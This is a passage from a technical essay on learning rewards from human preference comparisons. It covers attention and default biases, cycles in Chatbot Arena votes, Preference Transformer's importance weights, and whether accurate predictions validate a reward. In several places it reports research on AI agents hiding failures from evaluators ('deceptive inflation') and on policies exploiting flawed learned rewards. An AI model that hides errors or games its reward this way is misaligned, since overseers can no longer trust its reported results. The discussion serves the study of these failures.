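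### The cycle test

Varying attention can leave a trace in the choices. If every option has a single score $r$, the log-odds for each pair are a difference between two scores, and around any loop they cancel:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities. One option is given a score of 0, and the score of each other option is the sum of the log-odds along any path of comparisons from it to that one. Every path gives the same total because the log-odds around each loop sum to zero.

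Scores can pass this test and still be wrong, because it detects inconsistency but not a bias that raters apply consistently. If raters favour every confident reply by the same amount, whatever its content, that bonus also cancels around every loop and becomes part of the learned reward.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing's main example has three options, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. Attention differs between the pairs. The number $e$ is small and positive, and the last column uses $e=0.4$.

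| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Choices of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | $e$ | $e$ | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | $e/2$ | $e$ | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | $5e$ | $5e$ | 88% |

Every majority is correct. But the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to $e+5e-e=5e$ rather than zero, so no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate them.

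Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. When the log-odds are small and all three pairs are equally common, the fit is approximately the one that minimises the squared errors,

$$(r_A-r_B-e)^2+(r_A-e)^2+(r_B-5e)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $r_A$ and $r_B$ to zero gives

$$2r_A-r_B=2e,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=4e,$$

and hence $r_A=8e/3$ and $r_B=10e/3$. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and most people choose it over B. At $e=0.4$ the approximation is rougher, but the exact fit has the same order, with scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. It predicts that people choose A over B 47% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. More labels wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact choice probabilities.

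The reversal occurs because the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others when all pairs are equally common, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, which averages 64%, so the fit ranks B above A. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as an approximate Borda election among the raters.

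The reversal in this example requires rather unusual conditions. For small log-odds, B ranks above A only if its log-odds against C exceed A's log-odds against C plus twice A's log-odds against B, which here means more than $3e$. If comparisons of A with B were more than twice as common as each of the others, A would come first again. Raters must also easily notice B's advantage over C but barely notice A's, although A's is twice as large. That could happen if C is nearly identical to B except for one obvious flaw, while A differs from both in many ways. The example therefore proves that reversals are possible but does not show how common they are.

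### What more labels can and cannot do

In that example, counting majorities instead of using the fitted scores recovers the right order, but only because there are no defaults. Xing proves that for any reward function and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even without defaults, any reward that agrees with every majority fits the data for some levels of attention, so A might be worth 2 or 200. Each label depends on reward, attention and default only through their combination $\eta+\beta\Delta$. More labels give a more precise estimate of that sum but don't separate reward, attention and default.

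In a more favourable case, there is no default, attention $\beta$ is known, and the only question is which of two options is better. If the true difference between them is $\delta$ and the log-odds are small, the share of people who choose the better option exceeds one half by about $\beta\delta/4$. The sampling error of a share from $n$ labels is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the number of labels needed to detect this excess grows in proportion to $1/(\beta\delta)^2$. Xing shows that no method can avoid this growth. With a true difference of 2 and an error rate of at most 5%, any method needs at least 82 labels when attention is 0.1 and at least about 8,100 when it is 0.01. A simple majority vote would need roughly three times as many.

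Differences that evaluators don't notice are a problem for methods that save labels by asking people about the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label is most informative about the difference in reward when the probability of preferring either option is near 0.5. But if people split evenly because nobody can see the difference, their labels are random and contain no information about that difference.

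### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models that the platform selects, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

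Xing measured the share of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores can represent, and found it was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing also simulated 2,000 datasets from the best-fitting scores, and these averaged 2.5% (p = 0.008). One score per model therefore describes the votes closely but not exactly. After a correction for sampling noise, representing the votes with these scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit.

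The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1%, compared with 4.5% expected by chance) and absent for mathematics. Xing finds this order suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but many mathematical answers are hard to evaluate too. The coding result was also not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.088), and the overall result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

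Voters who pay full attention can also produce cycles if they disagree. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, and the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the program's input, such as the voter's identity. Xing accepts that pooling votes across people and prompts can create cycles. Time may matter too, since the site's voters and the mix of models it pairs both change over the months.

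Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the attention explanation on 1.8 million Arena votes. They argue that if it were right, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should split more evenly than the models' scores imply. Instead, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, and those between two sizes from the same generation 1.26 times. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

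This counts against the idea that similarity makes a difference hard to see, but perhaps not against Xing's equation. When two answers are nearly identical, a reader may go straight to the sentence that differs and pay it close attention. One weakness of the equation is that it fits either result, so it rules out very little without a separate measure of attention. Bakshi and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of disagreement among voters. When they corrected the scores for similarity, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

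They also point out that the Arena scores a model across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores a reply to a particular prompt. Cycles that come from mixing prompts therefore need not affect reward models. Xing's case study shows that a single score per model does not quite fit these pooled votes, but it does not establish what role attention plays.

### Gaze and response times

A second case study uses an experiment in which the true difference is known. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) asked 25 people which of two lines was closer to a target angle and tracked their eye movements. Participants were right 86% of the time and took 1.85 seconds on average.

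Xing reanalysed 31,854 of these choices. Each one-step increase in the difference between the lines raised the log-odds of choosing the better one by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a one-step difference, the least sensitive participant therefore chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. The multiplier clearly varies between people, though in this task it must reflect eyesight and effort as well as attention.

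Response times contained information that the choices lacked. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds when the lines were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A single response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, but a single choice carried just 0.0001 bits, because it records only which line the evaluator picked.

Gaze was related to the default instead. At a given difference in quality, looking at one line for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the line itself. People may look longer at a line because they are already about to choose it, but a second experiment by Tavares and colleagues supports the idea that looking longer also influences the choice. Each trial ended once the person had looked at a randomly selected line for at least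 0.8 seconds and at the other for at least 0.2. When the lines were equally good, the probability of choosing the left one was 14% higher when it was the selected line than when the right one was. Where people look can therefore change what they choose, at least for angled lines. Neither experiment involved preferences about the behaviour of an AI system.

### Brief events and events out of view

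Xing's data contain no recordings of robots, so applying them to robots is an inference. Suppose a delivery robot takes a short cut and clips a resident's foot for a fifth of a second. People who noticed the contact would rate this delivery 4 points worse than a clean one and choose the clean one 98% of the time. If attention to the contact is only 0.05, they choose the clean one 55% of the time, and the program learns a penalty of 0.2. Suppose the short cut also saves time, which everyone notices and values at 0.5. The short cut then has a learned reward of 0.3 but a true value of −3.5, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will take it on every delivery. This is plausible for hurried judgements like those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The regret model wouldn't help, because people can't penalise a mistake they didn't see.

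An evaluator can't see contact that happens behind a corner, however closely they watch the recording. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what happens and judge by what they believe about the rest. The learned reward then measures how good the behaviour looks to them. In the paper's example, an AI agent tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message visible or hide it. An evaluator who sees no error can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install anything.

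Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0, and the person thinks that a log without errors means an untouched system nine times out of ten. The person then values the hidden failure at −0.5 and the visible one at −5, and so prefers the hidden failure with probability 0.99. Nearly all the labels favor the hidden failure, even though the two outcomes are equally bad. In Xing's model, this would be a true difference of zero and a large default.

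Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy that maximises this learned reward but is not truly optimal must have at least one of two faults. They call the first deceptive inflation, where the policy makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. They call the second overjustification, where the policy does worse at the real task in order to make a good impression, as when an agent fills its log with needless detail to reassure the user. They also mention an earlier case in which evaluators misjudged the movement of a simulated robot hand.

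### Better views, extra signals and stronger assumptions

The most direct response is to help people see more. Slow motion would make the clipped foot easier to notice, and a second camera would help show a contact behind the corner. For text, researchers have proposed having AI systems help with the evaluation, or argue against each other in front of a human judge. Xing's bound can be used to estimate how much such aids help, since doubling attention to a small difference is equivalent to collecting about four times as many labels. But an aid can also direct people towards whatever its designer thought important, and Tavares and colleagues' second experiment suggests that steering people's gaze alone can shift their choices.

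Another proposal is to collect response times. It usually relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the boundary for one of the options. In the setting of *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a program can adapt to people with unfamiliar rewards from choices and response times together, but not from choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) tests the approach on people's preferences between images and reports clear gains over methods that use only choices.

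Results for text are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on choices by 227 crowd workers and ranked each worker's comparisons by speed, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The speed rankings didn't help, possibly because the workers also had to give reasons and fill in ratings, which lengthened the recorded times. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal of strength, and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points.

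Response time and agreement may also fail to solve Xing's problem. If a difference is hard to see, evidence about it presumably builds up at the rate $\beta\Delta$, so a large hidden difference produces the same slow, divided choices as a small visible one. A rater who misses the clipped foot will respond as if the two deliveries were equally good, and so will the other three if they miss it too. These signals can show how strongly raters noticed a difference, but not how strongly they would have noticed it on a closer look.

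Stronger assumptions or richer questions can make some of the missing quantities identifiable. Bakshi and colleagues assume that the decisiveness of a pair depends only on how the two models are related or how similar their answers are, which they measured without using the votes. They therefore need only one to three extra parameters instead of a free multiplier for every pair. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options can't reveal how far people's valuations of different options vary together, but choices of the best of three can. Lang and colleagues show that if the program knows what evaluators believe about the parts they can't see, the evaluators' choices sometimes determine the true return up to a constant. In other cases, rewards with very different best policies give the same expected return for everything an evaluator might see, so no number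 of comparisons can distinguish them.

An experiment could test directly for hidden differences by having one group judge a pair of recordings at normal speed and another group judge the same pair in slow motion. If slow motion raises attention from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ and leaves the default alone, the log-odds change by $(\beta_2-\beta_1)\Delta$, which has the same sign as the true difference. If the share favouring one recording rose from 55% to 80%, that recording would be better, and the first group would have missed part of the reason. If the share fell to 35%, the recording would be worse, and its original majority would have come from the default. Xing lists experiments on evaluation time, access to information and AI assistance as future work.

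## Do importance weights show that a model found the events people care about?

A model cannot learn about an event from people's choices if nobody noticed the event. For events that people do notice, the first disagreement is over whether importance weights can show that a model has found them. Kim and colleagues interpret spikes in Preference Transformer's weights as critical events. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that these weights are hard to interpret because the model learns them only from labels on whole segments.

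### Many weights and rewards fit the same choices

A label affects Preference Transformer only through the scores of the two segments, and each score is a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose the labels imply that a two-step segment has a score of 0.9. Here are three ways to get it:

| Weights | Rewards | Score | Step with the spike | Step that a policy would seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 | First | First |
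| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 | Second | Second |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | None | Both equally |

The model predicts the same probability for every comparison with this segment in all three cases, so the loss is the same too. In a segment of 100 steps, far more combinations of rewards and weights can give the same score, since 100 rewards and 99 free weights determine it.

Other comparisons can distinguish the three cases, provided that a step's reward depends only on the step itself. Because the weights sum to 1, a segment that only repeats one event has a score equal to that event's reward, whatever the weights are. When people compare a segment of only the first event with a segment of only the second, they should choose the first with probability 0.73 if the top row is right, 0.27 if the middle row is right and 0.5 if the bottom row is right. Once the difference between the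 two rewards is known, the mixed segment's score determines the weights, unless the rewards are equal, in which case any weights fit.

Nobody can fill three seconds with falls or handovers, so real data rarely contain such clean comparisons. Preference Transformer also lacks the restriction that makes them work. It lets each reward depend on everything earlier in the segment, so a second handover in a row may have a different reward from the first. In principle, this freedom defeats any amount of data. Let $S(\sigma)$ be the correct score of each segment $\sigma$, and set

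$$w_H=0.9,\qquad \hat r_H=\frac{S(\sigma)}{0.9},\qquad \hat r_t=0\ \text{ for } t<H.$$

The last step's reward may depend on the whole segment, so a large enough network could compute $S(\sigma)$ at that step and put all the weight there. The weighted sum would then equal $S(\sigma)$ for every segment, and the model would predict all choices as well as any model could. But a plot of its weights would show a spike at the final frame of every recording, even if a fall in the middle determined people's choice.

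Kim and colleagues' network is unlikely to reach that extreme, because it has only one transformer layer before the one that computes the weights, and they trained it for only 10,000 updates. Milder versions are harder to rule out. For example, the weight might spike a second after the fall, when the reward is still low because of it.

Training may also favour one solution when several fit the data. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* describes an artificial task from 2026 in which different attention patterns give identical predictions, but training consistently finds the sparse one, where separate parts of the network draw on separate positions. A similar tendency in reward models would make spikes more repeatable. The spikes would be correct only if people's judgements also rest on a few moments, which is the hypothesis they are meant to support.

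### The policy can reverse the fitted ranking

Even with the right weights, the policy could learn a behaviour that people like less, because Kim and colleagues train it on the rewards without the weights. For example, one behaviour might have rewards of 0.6 and 0.6, and another might have rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first has a weighted score of 0.6 whatever its weights are, and the second has 0.9, so the model predicts that people prefer the second. Even if that prediction is correct, training favours the first, because its unweighted rewards add up to 1.2 and the second's add up to 1.0.

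A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. If $\bar r$ is the average reward in a segment of $H$ steps, then

$$\sum_t w_t\hat r_t=\bar r+\sum_t\Bigl(w_t-\frac1H\Bigr)(\hat r_t-\bar r).$$

The last term is positive when high weights fall on high rewards and negative when they fall on low ones. It is 0 for the first behaviour and 0.4 for the second, which more than offsets the first behaviour's 0.1 lead in average reward. If this term were zero for every segment, the weights would not affect the predictions. So weights help predict people's choices only by moving scores away from the plain average, which the policy maximises when runs have equal length.

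The gap between the weighted score and the plain sum of rewards could be large for rare, serious events. Suppose a fast robot earns 0.5 on each of 99 steps and −2 on the step where it falls, while a careful robot earns 0.3 on all 100 steps. If the fall has half the weight and the other steps share the rest equally, the fast robot scores −0.75 and the careful one 0.3, so the model predicts that people choose the careful robot 74% of the time. But the plain sums are 47.5 for the fast robot and 30 for the careful one. A policy trained to maximize the plain sum learns to run fast and fall, unless the fall also reduces the robot's later rewards, as it often would.

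A taller spike in the importance weights may even mean that the policy has less reason to avoid the event. A fall that should lower the score by 1 can have a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −2, or a weight of 0.05 and a reward of −20. The second version penalizes the policy ten times as much for falling, even though its smaller weight makes a less convincing plot.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

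Preference Transformer's importance weights are averages of attention weights, the proportions in which a network draws on different parts of its input. Researchers in language processing have debated since 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. Most of these used a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Attention then averages the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

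For the first test, the researchers measured how much the prediction responds to small changes in each word, and how much it changes when a word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the first measure was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the second was about 0.3. For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the highest weight was on "waste", but moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

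Attention did better with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, and the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers the correlation by mixing information from all the words before attention is applied. Preference Transformer also mixes information, since its vector for each step summarises everything up to that step. A spike in the importance weight at one step may therefore reflect something that happened earlier.

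The arithmetic of a weighted average also helps to explain why shuffling can do so little. Suppose someone removes a step with weight $w$ and reward $\hat r$, the other steps take over its weight in proportion, and their rewards stay the same. The score $S$ then falls by

$$\frac{w(\hat r-S)}{1-w}.$$

If a step's reward equals the segment's score, removing that step doesn't change the score, however high the step's weight. After a robot falls, for example, every later step may have the same low reward, and then the score hardly depends on which of them has the spike in weight.

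Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had given themselves too much freedom. The alternative weights were chosen separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two sets of news texts this made almost no difference, so they dropped these from later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
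- They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film-review sentences but fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, to test whether the weights carry useful information.
- They trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible.

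The second network succeeded. On film reviews its attention was far from the original, but its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its weights were much less useful to the simpler network, however, as these F1 scores show:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
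|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary training thus tends to produce attention that carries information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives exist, and warn against treating attention as the "one true, faithful" account of a network. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the network does. Kim and colleagues' curves are plausible, but their comparisons don't include a Preference Transformer with equal weights, which would be a natural first check on whether the learned weights make a difference.

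The dispute has since narrowed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), two methods have become standard for transformers. One combines attention across layers, and the other traces the output backwards through the whole network so that the contributions add up properly. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention into established explanation methods.

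Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention is useful for forming hypotheses, but that claims about what drives a prediction require an intervention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) roughly follows this practice. It treats attention as a partial explanation of why a model assigns particular laws to a case, then removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so such tests can make both look unimportant.

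Even faithful importance weights identify only the steps that determine the reward model's score, and people may have judged by other steps.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check a model's account of individual steps is to use a task where the answer is known. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) did this for rewards that depend on the past. In four of its five tasks, an agent moves around a plane and earns reward in a treasure zone, but the reward also depends on something missing from the state, such as the time or whether the agent has already fetched a key. The fifth adapts the game Lunar Lander so that the spacecraft has to land, then take off again and hover.

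A program labelled each run with its total reward. One model predicted this total from the whole run. The researchers calculated the reward for each step as the change in the model's prediction when that step was added to the run. These changes always add up to the predicted total. A second model produced a reward at every step and was trained on the sum of those rewards. The table gives the mean squared errors, with Lunar Lander in different units from the rest.

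| Task | Total, whole-run model | Total, step-by-step model | Single steps, whole-run model | Single steps, step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 3.15 | 7.31 | 101.8 | 0.26 |
| Moving treasure | 13.04 | 11.13 | 3.03 | 0.07 |
| Key | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Charger | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.42 | 1.22 | 120.2 | 9.3 |

A model can predict totals accurately while predicting single steps badly. The whole-run model predicted totals better in three of the five tasks but was worse at single steps in all five. On the timer task, its single-step error was nearly 400 times as large, although this figure varied a lot between training runs.

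The results are also encouraging, because the step-by-step model recovered rewards it had never seen, and an improved version did even better on average. In the charger task, the treasure is worth more to an agent that has charged for longer. In one of the hand-designed test runs for this task, the agent kept moving in and out of the charging zone, and the improved model's internal state tracked the charge correctly. However, these models learned from exact totals, which contain more information than comparisons. No person judged the runs, and the models have no importance weights. Kim and colleagues trained the improved version on preferences and used it as their history-based comparison model.

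Tests of attention weights themselves come from medical imaging, where a network often has one label for a whole scan and must learn which parts matter. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza et al., 2026) used a controlled version of this problem, with sets of handwritten digits labelled by whether they contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard network scored 99.1 out of 100 at classifying the sets. Its attention located the digits that supported the label fairly well, scoring 86.8. But when the researchers also took low attention as a sign of evidence against the label, the average score for locating both kinds of evidence was only 53.1.

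The remedy adds a second set of weights, trained to stay close to the first while leading to a different prediction. This raised the average to 89.7 and left accuracy on whole sets about the same. So the labels contained the information, but ordinary training could succeed without the weights reflecting it.

A test on real brain scans gave a less favourable result. Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026) used 21,744 scans with labels for bleeding in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, and checked the attention against separate labels for each slice. Three networks with learned attention classified whole scans well, scoring 0.919 to 0.925 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They scored between 0.736 and 0.831 at ranking slices with bleeding above slices without it. A fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the image,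 scored 0.850 because bleeding usually occurs near the middle.

The same could happen with robot recordings. If most successful clips reach the goal near the end, a weight that always rises towards the end will often coincide with success. Harvey and colleagues' networks also classified whole scans just as well with equal weights, at 0.920, so good attention made little difference to this task. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) finds that a model may pick out the wrong items and still classify correctly, or pick out the right items and classify incorrectly.

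### The distractor ball

Attention can also be checked against behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained agents on versions of Pong, one of which had a second ball that earned no reward. They measured attention by tracing the network's output back to the pixels and adding up the contributions for each object on the screen. Agents trained with both balls relied mainly on the rewarded one but continued to give the other some attention.

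The researchers then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which they could play only one of the two balls. The agents mostly played the ball that had received more attention, and those trained with the distractor still sometimes played the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

A second experiment changed what the agents saw in Breakout, a game where the player destroys bricks with a ball. Agents trained with two of the algorithms gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, and agents trained with two others gave about 20%. Changing the bricks' colour almost wiped out the first group's scores but hardly affected the second group's. Changing the score display or a wall, which received little attention, affected neither group's scores.

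This is good evidence that attention can reveal what an agent depends on, but the setting differs from Preference Transformer's in important ways. Beylier and colleagues studied policies, not learned rewards. The reward in their game was known and gave nothing for the second ball, so the agents' attention to it can't have come from a mistaken reward. Their measure compares objects on a screen, whereas importance weights compare moments in time. It also traces the output through the network instead of reading off attention weights. Their practice of testing an interpretation against behaviour still applies to importance weights. They cite Atrey and colleagues (2020), who found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations experimentally.

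### The right moment with the wrong reward

A model may pass all these tests, with its weight always spiking at the moment that decided the judgement, and still have learned the wrong reward for that moment. If the doorbell rings at every delivery, the weight spikes at the handover whether the model rewards the delivery or the bell. A judge marking the decisive moment would mark the same frame, so agreement with the judge doesn't show which of the two the model rewards.

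The spike at the right turn in Kim and colleagues' successful AntMaze segment is ambiguous in the same way. If the route to the goal turns right in most of the recordings, the model may have learned to reward right turns, and the plot would look the same. Testing the model in a maze with the goal on the left would show whether it rewards turning right or heading toward the goal.

The model can also identify the right feature at the right moment but learn the wrong relationship between that feature and reward, as Tien and colleagues' network did with the spoon's position. A weight that spiked when the spoon reached the mouth would have looked sensible, because the mistake appears only when the spoon is behind the head.

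### Tests that would settle the matter

The easiest test is to compare the weights across training runs. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of each reward model from different starting points, so they could have run this test, but they report only how well the resulting policies performed. If the weights spike in different places across copies that predict people's choices equally well, the labels haven't determined which events are critical. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the copies may share a bias, just as the bell curve for brain scans is the same every time.

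Another test is to ask the judges to mark the decisive moment right after they choose, before anyone has seen the model's weights. If the model found the events that mattered to the judges, their marks should match its spikes on new segments better than they match a fixed curve that ignores what the robot does. Kim and colleagues didn't collect such marks. People may be wrong about why they chose, so disagreement wouldn't prove the model wrong, but it would remove the main reason for calling the spikes critical events.

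Editing a segment gives more direct evidence about causes. An engineer could restart the simulation just before a fall, prevent the fall, and let the robot continue. If the fall was critical, both the model's score and people's choices should change. A change in the score alone would mean that the model depends on the fall more than people do. Chraki and colleagues tested only the model this way, using tissue images. Removing the parts with the most attention reduced accuracy more for their method than for a standard network. PRIMT, which edits robot trajectories with a language model, produces pairs of original and edited trajectories that would suit this test, but it uses them to train a reward function rather than to check importance weights.

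Researchers could test this by planting events that they know determine the preferences. A program could label pairs by a single rule, such as preferring the segment without a collision, and researchers could then check whether the weights spike at collisions. The artificial judge in Kim and colleagues' experiments weighed every step equally, so its labels did not depend on any special moment. The nearest equivalents are Early and colleagues' tasks and Chraki and colleagues' digits, but those models learn from totals and class labels. A version for preferences could also include a proxy, such as a light that flashes at nine out of ten collisions. Steps where only the collision or only the flash occurs would show which of them the weights follow, and the rewards at those steps would show what a policy would learn from them.

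## Do accurate predictions and successful policies show that the reward is right?

Researchers usually defend a learned reward by reporting that it predicts choices outside the training data, or that a policy trained on it performs well. Accurate prediction can be misleading: Tien and colleagues' policies failed even though their reward models had predicted more than 92% of held-out choices. A good policy is the aim, but its performance is also imperfect evidence that the reward is right, because a policy can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its reward.

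### An average and a maximum

Accuracy on held-out pairs is an average, so each kind of behaviour counts in proportion to how often it appears in the recordings. Policy training instead optimises for the behaviour with the highest reward, however rare that behaviour is in the recordings.

Suppose a robot can behave in 100 ways. The first 99 have true values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and the learned reward matches them exactly. The hundredth has a true value of −50, but the learned reward gives it 120. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, the learned reward misranks only the 99 that include the hundredth behaviour, so its accuracy is 98%. If only one recording in a thousand shows that behaviour, the accuracy on pairs of recordings is about 99.8%, and if none does, it is 100%. In all three cases, a policy trained to maximise the learned reward will choose the hundredth behaviour if it can find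 it.

A learned reward can also predict preferences poorly and still produce the best policy. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, and the reward ranks the best one first and the other 99 at random. It orders only about 51% of pairs correctly, but the policy that maximizes it still chooses the best behaviour.

The damage from a rare error also depends on how strongly the learned reward is optimized. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's replies has a flaw that raises its learned score by 1 point, and the other replies all have equal scores. Generating 16 replies and keeping the one with the highest score gives a flawed reply 0.16% of the time. Training on the same reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, can multiply the odds of a flawed reply by $e^{\beta}$. With $\beta=10$ this factor is about 22,000, and the best policy under the training objective gives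 flawed replies 69% of the time. Real training normally stops short of that optimum, but it can still favor high-scoring replies much more strongly than picking from 16 samples does.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Many tests of learned rewards, including Kim and colleagues' main experiments, train the policy offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. Offline algorithms generally steer the policy away from actions that the recordings don't cover, because the data don't show where those actions lead. This keeps the policy out of many situations in which a flawed reward is far too high. The policy can also perform well despite a bad reward if the recordings show good behavior.

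In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) measured how much the reward matters by replacing every reward in 17 tasks with either zero or the dataset's average reward. Most of the tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline training. The table shows the returns for six tasks, in units that differ between tasks.

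| Task and recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, moderately good | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| One-legged robot, mixed quality | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed quality | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
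| Merging traffic, random actions | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

Losing the true reward did little harm in 12 of the 17 tasks, by Shin and colleagues' measure. Their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and the algorithm imitates the recordings. That works well if the recordings show the task done well, but not if they show a ball rolling to random places in a maze.

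A constant reward can still provide some information about the task. The one-legged robot's run ends when it falls, so a positive reward for every step favours staying upright. On all five datasets for this robot, the constant reward did better than a reward of zero. In HalfCheetah, where every run has the same length, the results were mixed.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also tried random rewards and the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. One algorithm, ATAC, did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one when it learned from moderately good recordings of the one-legged robot. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it reached 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with the negated reward, which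 penalised everything the robot was supposed to do. Direct imitation of the recordings scored 53.3.

Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic offline algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0,$$

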